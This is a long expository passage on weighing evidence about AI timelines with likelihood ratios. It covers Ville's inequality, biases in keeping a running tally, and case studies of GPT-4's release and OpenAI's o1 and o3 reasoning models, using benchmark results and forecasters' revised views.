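The earlier table for a company's next flagship model had four outcomes, with likelihood ratios from 0.7 to 1.7. If the short hypothesis is true, the expected weight of evidence from that release is only 0.26 decibans, so it would take about 39 independent releases to expect a total of 10 decibans, a factor of ten. Learning whether AI does research unaided by the end of 2028 is far more informative, because the likelihood is 36% under the short hypothesis and 3% under the long one. The expected weight is 2.7 decibans if the short hypothesis is true, about as much as from ten flagship releases, and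 1.4 if the long one is.

The total weight of evidence can be far from its expected value. Turing found that when the weight of evidence follows a bell curve, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its expected value. *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (Good, 2003) calls this "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics" because it shows how easily evidence can favour the wrong hypothesis. If the expected weight is 10 decibans, the standard deviation is a little over 9, and there is a 14% chance that the combined evidence favours the false hypothesis. For ten independent flagship releases, that chance is 29%.

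Jenkins (2020), in *Using evidence to make decisions*, shows the same spread in a simulation. He generated a spectral line 1,000 times, changing only the random noise, and each time compared two explanations of its shape. The ratios ranged from barely worth mentioning to more than 100. We can't rerun AI history to see this variation, as a scientist often can by repeating a measurement.

### The bound on misleading evidence

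If the long hypothesis is true, a correctly calculated running ratio has at most a 1/k chance of ever favouring the short hypothesis by a factor of k. The mathematician Jean Ville proved this result, known as Ville's inequality, in 1939. The chance of ever being misled by a factor of 11 is therefore at most about 9%, however many developments the forecaster counts.

A gambling analogy explains why. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) describes someone who starts with $1 and bets against a hypothesis at the odds the hypothesis implies. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair, and the gambler can't expect to make money. The running likelihood ratio behaves like this gambler's fortune. If the gambler stops on reaching $k, the average final fortune still can't exceed $1, so the chance of reaching $k is at most 1/k. If it were higher, those wins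 alone would push the average above $1. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) notes that the chance of ever doubling one's money in a series of fair bets is at most 50%.

The bound still holds if an observer checks the total every day and reports it when it is highest. But Shafer and colleagues explain that a record high is weaker evidence than the same number as a current total. A forecaster whose total likelihood ratio reached 11 in March and is back at 4 in December should multiply the prior odds by 4.

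Ville's inequality holds even when developments are dependent. The proof in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) uses the probability of each observation given all the earlier ones, as in the general rule above. But the inequality does require correct likelihoods. If a forecaster assigns a ratio of 1.1 to each of 25 developments that were equally probable under both hypotheses, the combined ratio will be about 11 every time.

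The bound is also weaker for a hypothesis with many pathways, because it then holds only on average over them. Suppose a sceptic thinks that long timelines would mean a 95% chance of a plateau and a 5% chance of a steady climb toward a distant goal. Under the short hypothesis, the sceptic gives steady progress a 70% chance. If progress is steady, the ratio will approach 0.7/0.05, or 14, in favour of short timelines and stay there. This doesn't violate Ville's inequality, which allows a ratio of 14 in up to 7% of long worlds. But if timelines are in fact long and progress is steady, the sceptic is certain to be misled. A bound that holds for each pathway separately requires what *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls an e-process. It is enough for most forecasters to give the steady long pathway a probability they could defend.

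### Errors in the tally

People who keep a running total usually collect developments that favour one side. How much this matters depends on the likelihoods behind each ratio of 1.1. If a good result has a likelihood of 99% under the short hypothesis and 90% under the long one, a bad result has likelihoods of 1% and 10%, which give a ratio of 0.1. One bad result then cancels 24 good ones. If the likelihoods of a good result are instead 55% and 50%, each bad result has a ratio of only 0.9, but there should be many of them. Even under the short hypothesis, the chance of 25 good results in a row would be about 3 in 10 million, so a list of 25 good results and no bad ones would mainly show that whoever compiled it had left out bad results.

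Quiet months are easier to forget, since they produce no headline. Suppose notable advances arrive at random, at an average rate of 11 a year under the short hypothesis and 10 a year under the long one. Each advance has a ratio of 1.1. But the short hypothesis also predicts less time between advances, so the time that passes counts against it. After n advances in t years, the ratio is

$$1.1^{\,n} \times e^{-t}$$

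For 25 advances in two and a half years, this gives 10.8 × 0.082, or 0.89. The 25 developments seemed to favour short timelines by 11 to 1, but now slightly favour long ones because they arrived at exactly the rate expected under the long hypothesis.

Rounding to whole decibans causes the opposite error. A ratio of 1.1 is 0.4 decibans, and a forecaster who rounds that to zero for each of 25 developments gets a combined ratio of 1 instead of 11. At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, Good persuaded his colleagues to record weights in half-decibans. This lost little accuracy because rounding errors mostly cancel in a long list of varied numbers. When every entry is 0.4, the errors add up instead, and rounding to half-decibans would give the same 25 developments a combined ratio of 18. It is better to keep the decimals, or to judge a year of small developments together. If the correlation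 is 0.3, though, rounding every ratio to 1 does much less harm than multiplying them all, since the right total is only 1.3.

People can barely perceive a ratio of 1.1, so a forecaster who gives that figure could easily mean anything from 1.0 to 1.2. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel over 25 developments, and the combined ratio probably lies between about 7 and 17. If the forecaster makes the same error each time, the combined ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 95. A repeated error seems more likely, because one person's optimism or scepticism affects every estimate. *Bayesian updating in real life* warns that people may remember many small updates in one direction without realising that they were all "the same gut check repeatedly". It suggests distrusting any huge total built up without a single surprise.

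### Refitting the whole trajectory

Some forecasters therefore periodically fit a model to the whole record of progress and derive a new probability from it, instead of multiplying likelihood ratios event by event. The AI Futures Project has published revised forecasts every few months since December 2025. In August 2026, a reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had influenced the latest revision. One of the forecasters replied that it had not, because they already expected a more powerful model every few months.

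In theory the two methods agree, because the general rule splits the likelihood of a whole trajectory into a likelihood for each event. In practice, refitting makes it easier to allow for correlated errors. Suppose a company publishes a new time horizon every month for a year, and each reading lands exactly on a trend that doubles every four months. The alternative hypothesis is a seven-month doubling time from the same known starting point, and each reading has a standard error of one doubling. Treating the twelve readings as independent gives a ratio of 42 in favour of the faster trend, while the last reading alone gives 2.3. Fitting all twelve together with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors gives about 6. This is well above 2.3 because an error shared by every reading shifts the line up or down without changing its slope.

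Refitting also makes it easier to correct old data. When METR revised its test suite, anyone keeping a running total would have had to recalculate every ratio based on the old horizons. The AI Futures Project made a similar correction to the starting point of *AI 2027*. It now thinks AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than the scenario assumed, which puts the world further behind the scenario's schedule.

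The method has its own form of double counting. Suppose the record up to April has a ratio of 3. If a forecaster refits the whole record each quarter and multiplies the previous quarter's odds by the result, those data will have contributed a factor of 81 after four quarterly updates. According to Good, evidence has zero weight the second time it is used. The forecaster should therefore either multiply the original prior odds by the ratio for the whole record, or multiply the latest odds by the ratio for the new data alone.

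When forecasters change both their model and their data, they can separate the two effects by first running the old model on the new data. Any shift in the forecast from that run comes from the new data, and the rest of the shift comes from the new model.

For weak developments, periodic refitting is the better method because it requires one estimate of how the errors are correlated, instead of dozens of ratios close to 1 that nobody can judge. Forecasters shouldn't wait until the next quarter to update on an event with a ratio far from 1. The AI Futures Project, for example, published an extra update after METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026. The next regular fit should include that report with the other evidence, without multiplying by its ratio again.

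### Whether three agreeing anchors are independent

Different methods of forecasting the same date can also share errors. Kokotajlo regarded the similar dates from his three anchors (coding uplift, revenue and time horizons) as independent because he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce.

Guessing blind helps prevent a forecaster from choosing inputs that produce a familiar date, but it doesn't make the anchors independent within each hypothesis. Suppose the Automated Coder doesn't arrive until 2035. If growth in computing power had slowed, all three anchors would have been too early, since they all rely on the same model's forecast of effective compute. The same would be true if AI had kept improving at ordinary coding without learning to manage a large project. The data also overlap. Anthropic's staff supplied one of the main estimates of uplift, and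 Anthropic's sales influenced Kokotajlo's estimate of revenue growth.

Some possible errors would not affect every anchor. An unrepresentative set of METR tasks would distort the horizon anchor but not the revenue one, and a fall in prices would do the reverse. *Combining Overlapping Information* examines the equivalent problem for experts whose opinions rest partly on shared information. If the errors of the three anchors have a correlation of 0.7, which seems reasonable, then by the formula for effective numbers the three together provide as much information as 1.25 independent anchors.

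Agreement between anchors is a reason to narrow the range around the date they give, but not to favour early dates, since three anchors could just as well agree on 2040. Kokotajlo's small increase in confidence was therefore a suitable response. He also moved his forecast one month earlier to account for a fourth method, which compares actual progress with *AI 2027*. Lifland used the same three anchors, and his median was still more than two years later than Kokotajlo's. Some of that gap comes from adjustments Lifland made outside the model, but it suggests that a second person's inputs are a better check on a forecast than a third anchor.

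## GPT-4, March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, almost three years after GPT-3, and many people shortened their timelines that spring. Forecasts from the preceding months survive, so we can check how much of what GPT-4 could do was unexpected.

### What people expected

The most systematic forecasts relied on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs. They estimate how much a language model's loss, the size of its errors in predicting text, will fall as its developers add computing power and data.

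People could trust scaling laws without expecting short timelines. Between about 2018 and 2021, some people relied on OpenAI's estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so they concluded that growth would soon have to stop and that an "AI winter" would follow unless AGI arrived first. The true doubling time was probably 6 to 10 months, so growth could continue for much longer.

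In February 2023, one forecaster used scaling laws to predict that GPT-4 would score 79.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The record at the time was 75.2%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and a commenter pointed out that the forecaster had expected about 50% more wrong answers than it gave. A July 2022 forecast had put the chance that the best score by mid-2023 would be at least 86.4% at about one in three. Forecasters on Hypermind had considered such a score nearly impossible.

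The release date was less surprising. In February, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 50% chance of a release by May. That month, Microsoft also began letting public testers use its new Bing chatbot, without disclosing that it ran on an early version of GPT-4.

Some people doubted that GPT-4 would be very useful. The essay *gpt-4 prediction*, for example, argued that language models acquire abilities in an unpredictable order. GPT-3 needed more scale to learn simple arithmetic than to translate well, and it couldn't understand Morse code. A forecaster could therefore predict GPT-4's loss correctly and still not know what the model would be good for.

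### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's results on many exams designed for people. On a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored around the bottom 10%. But GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for high-school students.

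A less famous result in the same report is more relevant to timelines. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of its own code, using models trained with at most 1/10,000 of the computing power. It fitted the curve

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

to the small models, where C is training compute and c is the loss that would remain however much compute the company used. The prediction was accurate. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute.

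OpenAI published these predictions together with the results and might not have reported a failure, so they are weaker evidence than forecasts published in advance would have been. The company also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one task, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

The bar exam score was later disputed. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) describes a reanalysis by Martínez, who compared GPT-4 with more representative groups of people. GPT-4 ranked at the 68th percentile of July test takers and the 45th percentile of qualified attorneys, but only the 15th percentile of attorneys on the written parts. This weakens the score as evidence that AI would soon do a lawyer's job, since so much of that job is writing. It has less effect on the size of the jump from GPT-3.5, because a tougher comparison group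 lowers GPT-3.5's rank as well.

The jump was also less sudden than the two percentiles suggest. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) had tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part three months earlier, and the model trailed human test takers by about 17% on average. But when either of its top two choices could count as correct, GPT-3.5 beat the human average in five of seven subjects. Allowing two guesses is generous, but GPT-3.5 often ranked the right answer first or second, and a reader could have expected a somewhat better model to pass.

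### Scaling still worked

GPT-4's release was evidence that scaling still worked and that the resulting jump was large. Its timing, March 2023, was also evidence. These three pieces of evidence have different likelihood ratios, and the ratio for scaling varies most from person to person.

In an invented example, two forecasters in February 2023 agree that the probability of AGI by the end of 2030 is 35% if the next big model improves as the scaling laws predict, and 10% if it doesn't. But one is 95% sure that the model will improve that much, and the other puts the chance at 40%.

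| | Trusts scaling laws | Doubts scaling laws |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in short timelines before the release | 34% | 20% |
| Likelihood of an on-trend model if short | 98.5% | 70% |
| Likelihood of an on-trend model if long | 93% | 32.5% |
| Ratio | 1.06 | 2.2 |
| Belief after the release | 35% | 35% |

The believer in scaling raises their estimate by about one point and the doubter by fifteen, which brings them to the same probability. The believer moves less because they had already counted nearly all of this evidence before GPT-4 existed. Doing so also exposed them to a larger drop, since a failure would have cut their estimate from 34% to 10%.

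### The size of the jump

A forecaster can avoid counting the same evidence twice by estimating the likelihood ratio for the size of the jump given that scaling worked. The example below uses invented likelihoods for the MMLU score.

| GPT-4's score on MMLU | If short | If long | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 76% | 5% | 7% | 0.7 |
| 76% to just under 83% | 45% | 50% | 0.9 |
| 83% to just under 90% | 42% | 37% | 1.1 |
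| 90% or more | 8% | 6% | 1.3 |

The actual score has a likelihood ratio of 1.1. The ratio is 1.02 if the result is described only as a score of at least 76%, and might reach 1.25 with a finer description. It stays low because one model could easily beat its forecast by seven points even if AGI takes until 2050. A forecaster who thought the score nearly impossible has mainly learned that their understanding of progress was wrong, and should rework it before calculating any ratio.

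### The timing

Whether GPT-4 was early or late depends on when the forecaster last updated. It came about two months earlier than the February Metaculus forecast, but later than some people expected in 2020. One forum commenter had seen OpenAI produce new models in 2019 and 2020, and was surprised when GPT-4 didn't appear in 2021. Another thought it looked like the obvious follow-up one might have predicted in May 2020, and nothing like three years of progress by such good researchers.

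In mid-2020, a forecaster might think a GPT-4 release in 2022 or the first half of 2023 was 40% likely under the short hypothesis and 45% likely under the long one, because the short hypothesis favours an earlier release. The ratio would be about 0.9. A forecaster who had already lowered their probability for the short hypothesis as 2021 and 2022 passed without GPT-4 has counted this evidence, so for them the release date has a ratio of about 1.

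Even a likelihood ratio of 0.9 may be too far from 1, since much of the delay had causes unrelated to the difficulty of AGI. OpenAI was turning GPT-3 into a product, had no strong competitor, and had to build far larger computing systems. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. According to its announcement, quoted in Willison (2023), it then spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model, which means training it to behave as intended.

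The ratios of 1.1 for the size of the jump and 0.9 for the timing multiply to about 1. The overall ratio is therefore roughly the ratio for scaling, which is about 1 for one forecaster and 2 for the other.

### What people said had changed their minds

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who had offered to bet against short timelines earlier in 2022, revised his view three months before GPT-4's release. In *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022), he gave a median of about 2047 for transformative AI, which he defined as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% in a year or has a comparably significant effect. He now thought language models could learn to reason over many steps more easily than he had believed. ChatGPT had helped persuade him, but he wrote that the change reflected "my own prior state of ignorance" rather than any major new capability. He had tried GPT-3 before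 but had never been good at prompting it.

Most of Barnett's other reasons also came from rethinking. He had underestimated how much companies might spend on training, a model he built had given a median of 2037, and he now expected regulation to delay AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20. He also gave some weight to almost everyone else updating in the same direction. He explained that he had changed his timelines months before GPT-4 came out, although he conceded one of his bets early when it was released, which looked like a reaction to it.

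Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made the most publicised revision to a timeline. According to the University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* (2023), he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take "20 years or less". If his old range implied a 10% chance of arrival by 2043 and his new one implies at least 50%, the odds rose from 1:9 to at least 1:1, a likelihood ratio of at least 9. That is much larger than GPT-4's exam results could justify for someone who knew the field as well as he did.

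Hinton's reasons explain some of the gap. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that Hinton had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain. He had come to believe that language models knew a thousand times as much as a person, with far fewer connections, and that many copies of a model could share what each one learned. He also thought GPT-4 was starting to show common sense. Of these reasons, only the common sense was specific to the new generation of models. Digital copies could share what they learned long before 2023, so he was giving new weight to an old fact.

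It is also hard to say how much of the change came from GPT-4 itself. AI Business' *Going Beyond Sci-Fi* gives the model particular credit, but the university's account of the March interview mentions ChatGPT, not GPT-4. Hinton's earlier estimate is uncertain too. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes a later interview in which he remembered having thought it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away".

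Less famous people on forums reported smaller changes. One said GPT-4 was close to what they had expected in the days before the release. Another thought it had arrived roughly on schedule, so the only question was how impressive it was compared with expectations. A third cut their average estimate from about four years to two and a half, partly from a gut reaction to GPT-4, but mostly because they now thought it would be easier for AI to improve itself. Someone also compared forecasts on six Metaculus questions before and after the release, and four seemed to have moved toward earlier dates.

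### Carlsmith's argument about predictable alarm

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed the same reaction in himself. He had expected language models to improve fast, but when he tried the newest ones, his gut was still surprised. He argued that people who can foresee this kind of alarm should feel some of it in advance. His subject was the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals, but the reasoning applies equally to timelines. It has four premises, here with his illustrative numbers for a future GPT-6:

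1. You think there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart".
2. If you met such a model, you would put the probability of catastrophe at 50%. If GPT-6 disappointed you, you would put it at 10%.
3. Your later opinion deserves your trust, because you will have seen more by then.
4. Your present probability should equal the weighted average of your possible later ones (the conservation of expected evidence).

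It follows that your probability today should be

$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 42\%$$

Someone who accepts all four premises and still says 10% is inconsistent. Carlsmith thinks this happens because a model that doesn't exist yet is abstract. A person asked to imagine a scary-smart GPT-6 might say it would raise their estimate to only 20%, which gives an average of 18%. They would then agree that, if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. When GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, they value the ticket at $50 and regret the deal.

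By the same arithmetic, someone in February 2023 should already have put the probability of AGI by 2030 at 35% if they saw an 80% chance that GPT-4 would raise their estimate to 40% and a 20% chance that it would lower it to 15%.

Carlsmith had made the mistake himself in 2021, when he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that AI advanced enough to cause one would exist by then at 65%. These figures implied that if such systems arrived, he would be 92% confident that they would not cause a catastrophe. He realised he would be far more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

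The premise about trusting your later opinion is the easiest to reject. Someone with a fear of flying knows they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but that gives them no reason to raise their estimate today. A fluent chatbot might similarly alarm people more than it informs them. Carlsmith generally trusts his later self about AI because he will have more data by then, but he calls this a judgment call. He adds that a person who expects to trust their future alarm must also be ready to trust their future calm.

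A predictable increase in worry isn't always a mistake. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the AI researcher Katja Grace, you are boating down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and one waterfall in ten is deadly, so your risk of dying is 8%. A mile downstream you will learn whether the waterfall exists, and your estimate of the risk will probably rise to 10%. Someone who thinks AGI is likely and its danger small could reasonably expect their worry to grow in the same way. But the example justifies an increase of only two percentage points, and a passenger whose estimate jumps to 50% on learning that the waterfall exists must have made a mistake at some point.

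The argument can't show which of the two is wrong. If someone said 0.1% last year without much thought and now believes 10%, Carlsmith advises them to admit the error instead of reporting a lower number than they believe to look consistent.

### The year without a clear successor

Progress among the leading models seemed to slow after GPT-4. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024. No model since has led for even a third as long. The lead has changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead has been about seven weeks.

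This was evidence for longer timelines. Suppose a year without a clearly better model is 35% likely under the short hypothesis and 45% likely under the long one. The ratio of 0.78 lowers a 35% belief in the short hypothesis to 30%. The forecaster who trusted scaling laws would then be slightly below where they started, and the doubter would keep about two thirds of the increase. Spread over twelve months, the ratio is only 0.98 a month, too small a change to notice from reading the news. People who had revised their timelines on a single day in March had no similar event to prompt a revision in the other direction.

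The ratio could easily be closer to 1. The Decoder offers two readings of the long lead: rivals needed a year to match a model that was an outlier at its launch, and competition has become much fiercer since. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 seven months before the release, so its rivals started well behind and spent some of that year catching up. But if GPT-4 led partly because of one company's head start, the jump in March 2023 also made the whole field seem to be moving faster than it was. A forecaster who uses the head start to explain the quiet year should therefore also reduce the ratio they assigned to the jump's size.

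## The reasoning models o1 and o3

While other companies were catching up with GPT-4, OpenAI was developing a different way to improve its models. On 12 September 2024 it released an early version of o1, usually considered the first reasoning model, and on 20 December it announced a much stronger one, o3. The models' high scores and their new training method need separate likelihood ratios, because older methods can also produce high scores, and a new method can matter even if its first scores are modest.

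### How the models work

The method applies reinforcement learning to problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a program that must pass tests. The model writes a chain of thought for each problem, and training makes it more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct answers. It learns to break hard steps into easier ones and to try something else when an approach isn't working. After training, the model can use more computation to answer a question by writing a longer chain of thought or by making many attempts and choosing among them.

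OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy rose with more computation in training and with more computation in answering. On AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, and 93% when a trained scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. Human raters did not prefer the early version of o1 to GPT-4o on some language tasks.

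OpenAI's charts show accuracy rising in a nearly straight line, but the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computation again. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes how researchers got similar results without a reasoning model, by running language models up to thousands of times on each problem and keeping the best solution.

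### What o3 scored

The most famous result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, gives o3's results on 100 unpublished puzzles with two amounts of computation.

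| Computation | Attempts per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 6 | $26 | 75.7% |
| 172 times as much | 1,024 | $4,560 | 87.5% |

The costs are ARC Prize's later estimates. It had paid people about $5 a puzzle. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the test's public training set, which thezvi, in *o3, Oh My*, puts at 200 to 300 examples. An OpenAI employee said these were a tiny fraction of the training data, but ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 trained without them.

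The other striking result was on FrontierMath, a set of original problems written by mathematicians. Epoch AI, the research institute behind it, designed the problems so that a program can check the answers. Earlier models had solved about 2%, and OpenAI announced that o3 solved 25.2%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes OpenAI's Mark Chen as saying that o3 achieved this in "aggressive test-time compute settings".

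OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The Decoder reported that the company had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, and had promised orally not to train on them.

### Tests of the released model

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and independent testers got much lower scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it often returned no answer, so ARC Prize left those results off its leaderboard. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version on which people average about 60%, o3 scored under 3%.

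o3 scored about 10% on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's own test, according to Crouse's *OpenAI's o3* (2025). Epoch AI had changed the set of problems since December, and later found that many of them were faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so o3's score is only roughly comparable with later scores.

The lower scores don't show that the December results were false, because OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, with less computation available for each answer. OpenAI also hadn't trained this version directly on ARC-AGI-1. It still scored 53%, far above the roughly 30% typical of systems that write a single chain of thought. For timelines, what a company can do at any price matters more than what it sells, because prices usually fall. But a forecaster should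 note that the December results required an unreleased model and a great deal of computation.

### A ratio for the scores

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI had given a median forecast of 25% for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, with an 80% chance that it would fall between 14% and 60%. o3 reached that median about a year early.

The forecaster should estimate the score's likelihood under each hypothesis as someone who already knows about o1, so that the score is counted separately from the method. The numbers here are invented.

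| Best FrontierMath score announced by the end of 2024 | If short | If long | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 70% | 78% | 0.9 |
| 5% to just under 15% | 18% | 14% | 1.3 |
| 15% or more | 12% | 8% | 1.5 |

The announced score has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If OpenAI had announced the 10% that Epoch AI later measured, the ratio would have been 1.3.

Both figures depend on the test measuring progress toward AGI, which was less clear by early 2025. The 25% score alarmed Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, who expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also alarmed the former Olympiad medallist who wrote *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. OpenAI then released o3-mini, a smaller model, and reported that it solved 32% of FrontierMath with the help of a programming tool. As far as the medallist knew, o3-mini could not solve any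 recent Olympiad problem. On Hungarian school problems, it did somewhat worse than the medallist had in ninth grade.

The post's explanation is that FrontierMath problems require a number or a similar exact answer, while Olympiad problems require a proof. Problems with numerical answers often need long calculation but few new ideas. Glazer replied that OpenAI had given its model far more time to reason than the public could, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable.

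Suppose there is an even chance that the high score came from something unrelated to timelines, such as a set of problems that happened to suit the model. In that case its likelihood is 10% under both hypotheses, and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.12 + 0.5 \times 0.10}{0.5 \times 0.08 + 0.5 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.11}{0.09} \approx 1.2$$

A reasonable range is 1.2 to 1.5, which raises a 30% probability of short timelines to between 34% and 39%.

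The ARC-AGI-1 score adds little to this, because it came from the same model. Programs using little computation were also close to beating the test by then. ARC Prize reports that a large combination of such entries to its own contest scored 81%. Reasoning also may not have been the main reason language models found the puzzles hard. A researcher whom thezvi quotes found that o1-mini solved 80% fewer puzzles when he enlarged the grids without changing the solutions. o3 may have done so well partly because it was the first model to read large grids reliably.

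### A ratio for the new method

A few weeks before OpenAI announced o3, news reports said that larger pretraining runs were disappointing OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, *Is AI progress slowing down?*). Many people who expected long timelines thought progress would slow once larger pretraining runs stopped improving models much. o1 was evidence that companies could find another way to improve them.

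In Tsvi's *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate, AI safety researcher Abram Demski takes o1 as a sign that the leading companies are willing to change methods when returns diminish. He counts two such changes in four years. The first was ChatGPT in 2022, for which OpenAI added training on human ratings to pretraining, and the second was reasoning models.

To turn this argument into a ratio, a forecaster has to ask how likely such a discovery was within two years if timelines are long. If important new methods turn up at random, at an average rate of r a year, the chance of at least one in two years is

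$$1 - e^{-2r}$$

Demski's count gives one discovery every two years, or one every four years excluding the discovery that the forecaster is trying to evaluate. Redwood Research estimated one trend-breaking breakthrough per decade. Suppose, for illustration, that new methods turn up twice as often if timelines are short.

| Rate if timelines are long | Likelihood if short | Likelihood if long | Ratio | 30% becomes |
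|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per decade | 33% | 18% | 1.8 | 44% |
| One every four years | 63% | 39% | 1.6 | 41% |
| One every two years | 86% | 63% | 1.4 | 37% |

Under this assumption the ratio can't exceed 2, however rare new methods are. A higher ratio requires a reason to think long timelines would make new methods much rarer than the assumption implies. Someone who believed the field had run out of ideas had such a reason and should have changed their mind considerably. But someone who thinks AGI needs many more ideas, as Tsvi does, would expect companies to find one occasionally and should hardly change their mind when they do.

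The idea was also less surprising than its timing suggests. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* cites work from 2021 and 2023 on how much computation at answer time can replace computation in training. In June 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hinted in an interview at research similar to what o3 seemed to do. OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023. Companies look for alternatives before their main method stops working, so it isn't a great coincidence that one was ready. A forecaster who had followed this work closely might have put the probability of a reasoning model by the end of 2024 at 80% under the short hypothesis and 70% under the long one, a ratio of only 1.1.

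Other companies quickly released similar models, and Willison lists some from Qwen, DeepSeek and Google that came out before OpenAI announced o3. These shouldn't each get a ratio of 1.6, since they mostly add evidence that the method was easy to copy.

### How people revised their views

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, had long argued that making language models larger would not lead to AGI. He wrote of o3 that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". He still held to his argument, though, because he thought nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more computation. In his view, o3 showed that progress depends on new ideas.

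He also denied that o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. He expected it to score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a lot of computation, while a smart person with no training would score over 95%. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

Forum readers reacted differently. One called the ARC result a huge update, having found Chollet's earlier arguments convincing and given a fairly significant probability to AGI being impossible this century. Another expected AGI in the 2030s and kept that forecast because planning and permanent memory were still missing. These reactions are compatible, since o3 was evidence mainly against the view that current methods can't lead to AGI, which the second reader had never held.

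Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry's claims, objected in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect* that OpenAI had shown o3 working only on mathematics, coding and puzzles, and on nothing open-ended. He also called the model "insanely expensive". Even Noam Brown, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, thought people were reading too much into the ARC score.

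By October 2025 the new method had become standard. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl point out in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that it had improved models largely without bigger training runs. They take this as a sign that more techniques remain to be discovered and that a plateau is less likely. Their inference is similar to Demski's, so it shouldn't count as further evidence.

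### Gains on checkable tasks

Training on checkable problems might do little for judgment. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares reasoning models with their likely predecessors. On three tests of mathematics and science, the gain was roughly what ten times as much pretraining computation would have brought. The reasoning models gained essentially nothing on about 10% of the benchmarks and more than five percentage points on most of the others.

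Most benchmarks consist of tasks with checkable answers, where the method works best, so the improvement may be less broad than it sounds. Reasoning models gained very little on a test of creative writing. The pattern isn't perfect, though, because they did do better on a test of open-ended answers.

The forecaster can split the 63% and 39% from the earlier table (for one new method every four years) by the kind of method the companies find. The split is invented.

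| Discovery within two years | If short | If long | Ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A method that helps mainly on checkable tasks | 38% | 31% | 1.2 | 34% |
| A method that helps on nearly all tasks | 25% | 8% | 3.1 | 57% |
| Either | 63% | 39% | 1.6 | 41% |

The evidence from 2025 suggests that the method works mainly on tasks whose answers can be checked, so 1.3 is a better estimate of the likelihood ratio than 1.6. Multiplying this by 1.2 for the scores gives a combined ratio of about 1.6 for o1 and o3, which raises a 30% probability of short timelines to 40%.

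### A gain that might happen only once

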